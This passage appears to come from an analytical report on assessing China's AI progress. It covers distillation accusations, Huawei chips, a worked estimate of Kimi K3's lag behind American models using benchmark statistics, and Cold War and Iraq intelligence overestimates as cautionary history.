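Beijing rejected the accusations without answering the details. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength", and the ministry told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Four of the accused companies did not immediately reply to the Associated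 Press, and The Next Web reported that none of the six had responded. The denials and the companies' silence are little evidence either way, since the government would deny the charge and lawyers would advise silence whether or not it is true.

### Hiding strength and advertising it

Intelligence services use the phrase *denial and deception* for a rival's efforts to keep information from them (denial) and to make them believe something false (deception). A company or state may want to look weaker than it is to avoid new export controls, or stronger to win customers and persuade Washington that controls are pointless.

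Huawei has had reasons both to overstate and to understate its capabilities. It promotes the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips, as a rival to Nvidia's 72-chip system. The CloudMatrix is faster, but only because it has more than five times as many chips, as the select committee pointed out. Yet in June 2025 Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States was exaggerating the company's chip achievements, according to a Reuters report that the committee cites. Each message served Huawei's interests at the time, so taking either at face value could mislead an analyst.

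DeepSeek's reported training cost is harder to classify. In its V3 technical report, the company gave a figure of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It wrote that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of building a frontier model. The run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000 that the Pentagon later said DeepSeek and its parent company had.

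The three agencies called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of data obtained by distillation. That may be right, but they don't give that cost, and research, staff and failed experiments may well have cost more. Although the figure was probably accurate for what it measured, it still misled people, and DeepSeek gained a reputation for extraordinary efficiency without lying. An analyst should therefore ask what a published number leaves out as well as whether it is true.

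Americans may use deception too. The agencies advise US companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it.

The best protection against being misled is evidence that the rival doesn't control or would find hard to fake. Huawei can make any claim about its chips, but TechInsights could open a 910C and see who had made the parts.

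### What armed forces can do with AI

FDD argued that even limited H200 sales would benefit the Chinese military. They might, but armies take time to put a new model to use, and much military AI runs on small computers inside drones and missiles, where a frontier model wouldn't fit.

A country with weaker models can still have the better ones in military use if its army adopts them faster. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by six months, but the American army takes three years to put a new model into service and the Chinese army takes two. The Chinese army would then be using models equal to American ones from two and a half years earlier, putting it six months ahead of the American army, whose models would be three years old. These delays are invented, but real differences in procurement could easily outweigh a lag of a few months.

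Evidence about the Chinese army's use of AI is plentiful but indirect. Procurement notices show what a unit wants to buy, and sometimes from whom, but not whether the product arrived or worked. Military journals contain proposals that the army may never adopt, though officers' complaints in them, such as the one about a shortage of language skills that the Pentagon quoted, are more credible because they are embarrassing. Arms fairs are advertising, and the Pentagon discounted the AI features on display at Zhuhai. Exercises come closest to real use, but commanders may script them and hide their best systems from foreign satellites. Analysts could reach moderate confidence about a narrow ability they have seen repeatedly, such as a drone following a fixed route, but could seldom have more than low confidence about how AI would perform in a war.

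The same behaviour can support several explanations of China's aims. The Brookings article on China's several AI races suggests that Chinese developers may not be putting all their resources into building the most capable model. When Beijing blocked imports of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, McGuire judged this "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The only alternative McGuire considered was that Beijing did not realise how few chips China could make. "Likely" would have been a safer term, because Beijing may also have wanted to protect Huawei's market. According to IDC, Chinese chipmakers took 41% of the domestic market in 2025, a year when many local governments had implicit orders to buy Chinese.

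### Questions, evidence and confidence

The ratings below apply the National Intelligence Council's definitions to open evidence. A well-placed secret source could justify a higher one.

| Question | Main evidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is a Chinese company's best private model ahead of America's best? | Chip shortage, published models, staff accounts | Moderate |
| How far are a company's private models ahead of its public ones? | Filings, papers, past release habits | Low |
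| Does Huawei make only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power? | Several production estimates, chip specifications, memory supply | High |
| How many Ascend chips did Huawei make last year? | Shipment data, teardowns, factory capacity | Moderate |
| How many will it make next year? | Company plans, memory stockpiles, factory yields | Low |
| How many foreign chips reach China illegally? | Court cases, customs records, traders' accounts | Low |
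| Did Chinese companies distil American models? | American companies' records, the three agencies' account | Moderate for the public, high for officials who can check the records |
| How much of China's progress depends on distillation? | Volume of requests, timing of releases | Low |
| Did Beijing know about the distillation? | The agencies' "likely", without published reasons | Low |
| Can the Chinese army use AI for a particular narrow task? | Repeated exercises, equipment, procurement notices | Moderate |
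| How well would its AI work in a war? | Exercises, military journals, arms fairs | Low |
| What does Beijing want from AI? | Official plans, spending, import decisions | Moderate for stated goals, low for private ones |

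## Writing the judgment: Kimi K3 in July 2026

Analysts have better evidence about a released model than about a secret one, but they still have to turn it into a sentence that officials can use. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was a hard case. Within days, informed people's estimates ranged from level with the best American models to eight months behind them.

The news site Axios dropped its hedges overnight. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), published on the day of the release, said that K3 "may rival" the best American systems and that China "appears to be" erasing the American lead. On Friday, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by stating that the lead "is gone". The second article's main evidence came from the leaderboards of Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better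 one. The next sentence made a weaker claim than the headline, putting K3 level with models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago".

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Newspapers changed the phrase as they repeated it. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* dropped "something approaching", and the line under its headline described K3 as narrowing the gap "within 'weeks'", which refers to when the gap will shrink rather than how large it is.

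Others thought the scores overstated K3's capabilities. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and reported that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggested three to five months.

### The evidence after one week

Moonshot claimed less for its model than the headlines did. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3's overall performance "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then five weeks and one week old. The blogger scaling01 (2026) went through the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* K3 beat Fable 5 on 12, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's seven-week-old Opus 4.8 on 30. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cyber skills.

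Independent results from the first week point in different directions.

| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end code | Votes on web pages | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Mostly agent work and short coding tasks | 57 | 60 (Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase | Office work with private files | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
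| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Expert mathematics | about 39% | close to 90% at best |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into attacks | 32% | 76% on average |
| The Last Ones | Steps completed in a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 | 28.5 on average |

The Arena result was K3's best, but the lead is small and covers only the narrow skill of making web pages. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, as they usually do on such leaderboards, a 48-point lead means voters prefer K3's web page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

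AA-Briefcase is stronger evidence for K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the benchmark's tasks as fully private, so Moonshot can't have trained the model on them, and K3 came second only to Fable 5. However, it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. K3 was far behind on mathematics. The Decoder reported its 39% on FrontierMath from Epoch AI's data, and scaling01 noted that K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

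K3's estimated lag behind American models depends heavily on which index is used. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored 57, compared with 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Scaling01 counted the time since the release of the American models that scored just above and just below K3, which gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same method on the Epoch Capabilities Index gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Scaling01 preferred Epoch's index because it estimates how hard each benchmark is, whereas the Artificial Analysis index uses weights chosen by people, with agent and short coding tasks making up 58% of the total.

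For the first few days, there was little evidence about K3's cyber skills. Thezvi collected a few private tests with conflicting results: one developer found K3 similar to GPT-5.5, and another found it worse than Grok 4.5, a weaker American model, on most of his security benchmarks. On 17 July OODA Loop summarised an opinion piece that judged that K3 "likely lacks dangerous cyber capabilities". The judgment includes a likelihood term, but no test could contradict it because "dangerous" has no agreed meaning.

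The last two rows of the table come from the joint report UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July, a week after the release. The exception is the 76% average, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported from the institutes' chart. K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 on both tests. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They wrote that K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models, but did not say how many months behind it was.

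### What 41 tasks and ten runs can show

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, all based on flaws in one browser component. The best American models reached the highest severity level on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 reached it on none.

A score of 0 out of 41 doesn't prove that K3 can never do it. Suppose K3 would succeed on 7% of tasks like these. The chance of 41 failures in a row would then be 0.93 multiplied by itself 41 times, or about 5%. A true rate above 7% would make the result rarer still, so by the usual 95% standard the result rules such rates out. The formula for n failures in n attempts is

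highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A quick estimate of the limit is 3 ÷ n, which gives 3 ÷ 41, or 7.3%. A stricter calculation, which allows for error in both directions, gives 8.6%. Both are far below the 49% that the best models scored, so an analyst can be very sure there was a gap on tasks of this kind. The result is weaker evidence about flaws in other software.

K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 0.25% to 45%, or from about one success in 400 attempts to almost one in two. A network's defender would want to know where in that range the rate falls, and ten runs are too few to determine it.

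The two strongest American models completed the attack in 7 and 6 runs out of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if two models were equally good. K3 and the strongest American model had 8 successes between them in 20 runs. There are 125,970 ways to pick which 8 of the 20 runs succeed. In 1,200 of them K3 has exactly one success and in 45 it has none. Counting the equally lopsided splits in K3's favour as well gives

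p = 2 × (1,200 + 45) ÷ 125,970 ≈ 0.02

Against the model with 6 successes, the same calculation gives about 0.06. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, so K3 was significantly worse than one model and not significantly worse than the other, because of a single run. If K3 had succeeded twice, p against the stronger model would have been 0.07. The sensible reading is that both comparisons point the same way and neither is conclusive. (A p of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the models are equally good.)

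The average number of steps is more informative than the count of full successes, because runs that stop at step 3 and step 30 both count as failures. K3 averaged 17 steps against 28.5, which is consistent with the ExploitBench result. Together, the two results make it hard to argue that K3 matched the best American models in cyber capabilities.

### A question that can be proved wrong

The claim "China has caught up" is so vague that almost any later result could seem to confirm it. An analyst drafting an assessment on 23 July should first replace it with a question that has a definite answer, which requires four decisions.

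The best choice is to compare publicly released models, which in July 2026 included K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April for selected users only. Scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch's index at 161, above K3's preliminary 155.5, and including it would widen the gap between K3 and the best American model. Including the models that Moonshot and its American rivals were still training would make the comparison impossible.

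General capability and cyber skills need separate questions because the results differ so much. The cyber question also has to specify whether safeguards are on. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which normally block many hacking requests, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The American models therefore compare better with K3 on what they can do than on what a member of the public could get them to do.

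The third decision is how to measure the lag. "Behind" can describe how long ago the American frontier was at K3's July level, or how long a Chinese company will need to reach the July frontier. Scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind by the first measure. It also projected that Moonshot's trend line would reach Mythos Preview's score on 23 December 2026, about eight and a half months after Anthropic announced that model. Most published figures use the first measure, as does the draft below, which defines the lag as the time since the release of the first American model that scored at least as high.

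The date matters because the lag grows every day until the next release. The date used here is 16 July, when people could first use K3, not 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

### From scores to likelihood words

For general capability, the analyst can start with K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index and convert its error range into months. The 90% interval that scaling01 calculated runs from 153.9 to 158.2. At the top, K3 would be about level with GPT-5.5, released in late April, less than three months before K3. At the bottom, it would be level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI scored at 154.0 and which came out in November 2025, almost eight months before K3. The gap is therefore about three to eight months, and the central score gives four to five.

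"Very likely", which means 80–95% in ICD 203, is a better choice than "almost certain" for a lag of more than two months. The lag would be almost certain if that interval covered all the uncertainty, but it doesn't, because the score used only a handful of benchmarks, Moonshot supplied some of the results, and K3 ran at its highest effort setting.

The confidence level goes in a separate sentence. Moderate is about right, because the scores are real measurements but the other broad index put the lag below two months. Because of that disagreement, the main alternative is that K3 may be closer to the frontier than Epoch's index suggests, since the preliminary score draws on several maths tests and maths was one of K3's weakest subjects.

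For cyber, the evidence supports calling a gap "almost certain", but analysts have to infer its size from other models, so that estimate needs a weaker term. CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, well above K3's 32%. The two set-ups may have differed, but the difference probably helped K3, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier one and 24% in the joint one. That puts K3 behind a model nearly three months old. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, which UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) had found level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. K3's lag on those attacks should therefore be under eight months. The resulting range of three to eight months is wide and warrants "likely" with low confidence.

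Two weeks after the release, Chris McGuire told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that the joint assessment "concludes it is likely closer to six months" in cyber. Six months fits the range, but the institutes did not give a number of months or use the word "likely", so an official who heard only the interview would attribute to them a judgment they had not made.

The analyst also has to explain the change since April, when CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Axios suggested that the cushion "may have collapsed", but it was comparing CAISI's estimate, which came from nine benchmarks, with K3's leaderboard results. On Epoch AI's index, the average open-weight lag was already only four months in May, so K3's lag of four to five months is no improvement. Thezvi similarly noted that K3's preliminary score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

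### A faulty draft and a corrected one

| Part | Faulty draft | Corrected draft |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | We have high confidence that China has likely caught up with the United States in AI. | When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, K3 very likely trailed the best publicly released American models by more than two months in general capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Our best estimate is four to five months. |
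| Confidence | In the same sentence as "likely", with no basis. | We have moderate confidence in this judgment. The index score is preliminary, and another broad index puts the lag below two months. |
| Cyber capability | K3 could pose a serious cyber threat. | K3 was almost certainly weaker than the best American models at turning software flaws into working attacks when testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards. It likely trailed the best publicly released American models in cyber by three to eight months. |
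| Confidence | None. | We have high confidence that the cyber gap existed, because two government institutes measured a large difference on two tests. We have low confidence in the number of months, which rests partly on results for other models. |
| Main alternative | None. | K3 may be closer to the frontier in general capability than the index suggests, because mathematics is one of its weakest subjects. |
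| Indicators | We will continue to monitor developments. | These would change our view: a final index score for K3 above 158; a Chinese model that reaches the highest severity on ExploitBench; a Chinese model that completes the simulated network attack in most runs. |
| Change since April | The gap was previously eight months. | CAISI's figure of eight months in April was for a different model on different tests. The lower figure here does not show that the gap has narrowed. |

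The corrected draft is several times as long. If an official will read only one line, it should be the sentence on general capability, with its date and measure, because a reader can check it later without asking the author what it meant. The threshold of 158 in the indicators is GPT-5.5's approximate score. If K3's final score were higher, the first American models to match K3 would be less than two months older than it, and the main judgment would be wrong.

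K3 came first in front-end code, so someone who cares only about building web pages could defend the faulty draft's "caught up", but the draft doesn't limit the claim to web pages.

### What later tests found

The best later check on general capability is Raschka's December count, which uses an Artificial Analysis index and put K3 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. Counting from 16 July, as the corrected draft does, gives 84 days. The judgment of "more than two months" held up. The best estimate of four to five months looks too long on this index, but the draft named Epoch's index, and Raschka's count doesn't show whether the estimate was too long on that one. The lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months that scaling01 took from Artificial Analysis in July was too short.

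Axios was wrong that the lead had gone. Fedasiuk's claim is harder to judge. A defender could call 84 days, or twelve weeks, "something approaching a matter of weeks", but few officials who read that phrase in July would have pictured as many as twelve.

Anyone reconstructing a draft in December knows roughly how things turned out, so the draft can't demonstrate foresight. A journalist's prediction from October is a fairer example. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3's successor would "almost certainly" become the top open-weight model on 4 November, when Moonshot was due to release its weights. Raschka's figures show that it did take the lead.

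That successor did not close the gap either. In early December it was 93 days behind by Raschka's count, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. K3 was three points behind at its launch, though the index may have changed in between.

The cyber judgment also held up when checked against the next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, released in August. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, ahead of K3. Barry placed it six to seven months behind the closed models, about where they had been in January or February. If K3 was weaker than GLM-5.3, it was at least five to six months behind in July. This is only a rough check because it combines results from different tests, but the estimate falls within the range of three to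 eight months.

GLM-5.3 also came close to triggering one of the indicators. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, whereas K3 had not reached the highest severity on any of the 41 tasks. The judgment about K3 was still right, but an official who remembered it as "Chinese models can't build complete exploits" was out of date within a few months.

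## Past overestimates of rival technology

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies could not photograph most of the places where the Soviet Union might be putting missiles, and they took almost four years to correct an estimate of Soviet missiles that was many times too high. By contrast, government testers ran Kimi K3 and measured its cyber skills within a week of its release.

### The bomber gap

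On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched 28 new Bison bombers fly past in three formations. Air Force intelligence officers assumed the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it showed. The next year, American intelligence agencies predicted in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States within four or five years, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprinted in the CIA history *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

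U.S. Air Force analysts forecast Soviet bomber production by taking the size of the Moscow plant from German wartime photographs, assuming two shifts of workers, applying an American formula for how production speeds up with practice, and adding a second plant that they expected the Soviet Union to build. They also believed that the Kremlin wanted to strike a long list of American targets, which by American calculations would take about 500 bombers. The production forecast matched this supposed goal, so each seemed to confirm the other.

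CIA economists led by Edward Proctor looked at the tail numbers in photographs of the Bisons. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each plane had left the factory, and the dates left no time to build the missing ones. The factory was therefore making Bisons in batches of five, not the ten that the Air Force had assumed, and the forecast was about double what it should have been. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew about Soviet aims.

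The quarrel over bomber forecasts ended only in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies dropped their high bomber forecasts because they reasoned that Moscow had switched to missiles, and Kaplan argues that the Air Force reused the number 500 in its missile forecasts. By mid-1960 the agencies estimated the whole Soviet heavy bomber force at 135 aircraft, including tankers, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which the State Department has since published.

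### The missile gap

US intelligence agencies gave their first full assessment of the threat from Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which the CIA has declassified. Nobody had a defence against such missiles at the time. The agencies wrote that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could probably have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

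The agencies' evidence for a missile programme was mainly four launches from a new test range. Two had put satellites into orbit, and the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought the other two had also been satellite tests. The agencies had no evidence for the figure of 500 ICBMs. They had "arbitrarily defined" it as a substantial force and then judged how soon Soviet industry could build one. In their 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs, and explained in a footnote that the numbers were not an estimate of "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

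As a judgment about industrial capacity, the estimate may even have been right. But politicians and journalists treated the 500 as a forecast.

In February 1960 the agencies approved *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which estimated what the Soviet Union would probably deploy. The figure for mid-1961 was now 140 to 200 launchers. This was a better method, but it looked as if the government was explaining away a threat. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who was chairing hearings on the subject, demanded to know why the CIA had changed the "yardstick".

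The new method still gave figures that were far too high. The table shows how many launchers the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1963, when it actually had 91.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | 400 (the CIA director's choice) | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
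| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | same as the main estimate |

Between June and September 1961 the agencies halved their forecast because of better evidence rather than better wording. The first successful film from an American spy satellite, in August 1960, covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. By the summer of 1961 satellite photographs showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel passing secrets to the West, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to 10–25 launchers. Later analysis put the number in mid-1961 at four.

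The agencies also worked out why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders probably decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. But they had built the weapons they wanted for a war in Europe. The September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of NATO countries.

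The United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* says officials had already briefed him, and rejects the story that he learned the truth only in office. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union.

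By 1967 the American force had grown to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech McNamara (1967) gave as defence secretary. An essay in The New York Review of Books blamed him for giving in to Kennedy over the missile gap and wasting billions of dollars. The estimates can't be the only cause of the build-up, since it continued for years after September 1961.

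### Team B

In 1976 the fear was the opposite, that the agencies had become too relaxed about Soviet forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that independent experts review the secret evidence behind the yearly estimate. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed and set up three panels, on Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and objectives. The panel on objectives became famous as "Team B".

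Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led Team B. *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a CIA memo, lists a retired head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the young Paul Wolfowitz among those present, and records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator. All of these men were known, or later became known, for their distrust of Moscow.

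*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel's report, argued that the agencies relied too much on "hard" evidence, such as photographs and intercepted signals, and too little on Soviet doctrine and history. The panel thought this had led them to assume that Soviet leaders wanted a stable balance, as Americans did, when those leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It also made some checkable forecasts, including that the Soviet Union would probably build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Soviet Union had about 235 by then. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since about 1976.

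The panel's oddest reasoning was about submarines. It had no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for finding American submarines without using sound. It suggested that the agencies might have missed one, rather than concluding that there was probably none.

Defenders think Team B identified lasting faults. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) criticises the estimates of the time partly for assessing each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and argues that such habits persist. The panel had some cause for complaint, because the agencies had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s. Paul Warnke, an arms control official, objected that nobody could usefully produce an "independent" analysis of a rival's objectives, according to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*. The historian Raymond Garthoff thought a team with such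 ominous assumptions was bound to reach ominous findings.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate's intelligence committee accepted that outside experts could properly review estimates and that the B teams had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it found that the organisers had filled the objectives panel from only one part of the spectrum of opinion. The committee did not try to decide whose estimates were right. In a memo drafted in February 1977, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an intelligence official wondered whether to call the B Team's report "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

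No weapons programme followed directly from the exercise. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group, and several of its members joined the Reagan administration four years later. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses whether the outsiders contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. They may have, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also contributed.

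### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines were meant to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once, and the planners hoped people would be able to talk to them. Foreigners had heard about the plans at a conference in Tokyo the previous autumn.

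The loudest warnings came from outside government. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, whose subtitle called the project "Japan's Computer Challenge to the World". They argued that whoever led in reasoning machines would lead the world economy, and that the United States needed a national response. Their evidence was mainly the project's plan and Japan's impressive recent record. Japanese companies had just taken most of the market for the newest memory chips.

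Governments responded quickly. Britain's Alvey Programme, launched in 1983, had a budget of about £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. In the same year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over a decade. DARPA's leaders had their own reasons for wanting the programme, including developing a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, but the Japanese project helped them win support for it in Congress. American computer companies also formed a joint research company and hired Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, to run it.

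Japan spent more than $400 million and built much of the hardware. By 1992 its largest machines linked hundreds of processors and could perform over 100 million logical steps a second, within the planners' target range. But hardly anyone wanted them, because ordinary American computers had become fast and cheap and the Japanese machines could not converse or reason as the planners had hoped. The ministry eventually offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The American programme also missed many of its goals.

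If any intelligence agency put a probability on the Japanese threat, the figure played no visible part in the debate. A good forecast was possible because the plan had dates and numerical targets. An analyst might have judged it likely that Japan would reach its hardware targets by 1992 and unlikely that foreign customers would prefer the machines. People who raised the alarm confused meeting the targets with winning customers. It is easy to make the same mistake about China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

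Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that AI would become economically important, but wrong about when and how. Today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of data instead of following logical rules written by experts.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq in about three weeks, after senators asked to see one before they voted on war. The agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and that it possessed banned chemical and biological weapons. They had "moderate confidence" that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They did not explain what these confidence levels meant, according to a National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI.

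The evidence was old or thin. Iraq had possessed such weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and had lied about them. For its supposed mobile germ laboratories, the agencies relied heavily on a false story that an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball had told German intelligence. For the nuclear programme, they pointed to high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

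The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, writing that the known activities did not make "a compelling case" that Iraq was making an integrated and comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. It thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, though it accepted that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau limited its dissent to the nuclear question and did not dispute that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

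Congress authorised the use of force within two weeks of the estimate, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The agencies were right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range.

In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that most of the main judgments in the estimate on Iraq's weapons were overstated or that the underlying reports did not support them. It criticized analysts for "layering", or building new judgments on old ones without carrying over the uncertainty. The 2026 threat assessment did much the same with its two linked claims about Golden Dome. In 2005 a presidential commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments on Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that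 political pressure had changed those judgments, although the climate had not encouraged doubt.

### Why the estimates ran high

The missile gap is the clearest example of people reading "could" as "will". In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that its count of six Soviet ICBM tests had to be wrong. He reasoned that a country that would have 100 missiles within a year or two must have run many more tests. He was right that the two figures were inconsistent, but the forecast was wrong, not the test count. In late 2025, officials reportedly concluded that Huawei "could" make a few million of its best AI chips the next year, an estimate that is easy to misread in the same way.

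In each case analysts also filled gaps in the evidence with an assumption about what the rival wanted. The Air Force based its estimates of Soviet forces on Soviet ambitions, and Team B did much the same. Once analysts are sure of a rival's aims, they can explain missing evidence as good concealment. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

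Missing evidence does tell analysts something if they would expect to have seen the thing by now. The CIA's Roland Inlow calculated that building 500 operational missiles on the expected schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. Suppose analysts give a large programme even odds and think they would have had an 80% chance of spotting it. If they see nothing, the probability should fall from 50% to

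0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

The even odds and the 80% are invented. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief warned that dismissing such negative evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

Sources that stood to gain from high estimates also pushed estimates up. High estimates of Soviet bombers or missiles meant a larger budget for the American Air Force and more orders for Lanphier's employer. Feigenbaum's field stood to gain from a national AI programme, and Curveball wanted asylum in Germany. A rival may also exaggerate its own strength. Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and in June 1959 CIA analysts accepted the boast as fact. But a source with a stake in the estimate can still be right. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained from low estimates, and theirs were the closest to the truth.

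Caveats also failed to reach people who needed them. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, so strategists at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, saw only the Air Force's numbers. They tested their conclusions against Soviet forces of 150 and 250 missiles and thought this cautious, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50. In the interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that he understood only later that there were two rival estimates. In 2002 the CIA published a white paper on Iraq that omitted phrases such as "we judge" and the names of the agencies that disagreed, so the public got firmer claims than Congress did.

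### Whether overestimating is the safer mistake

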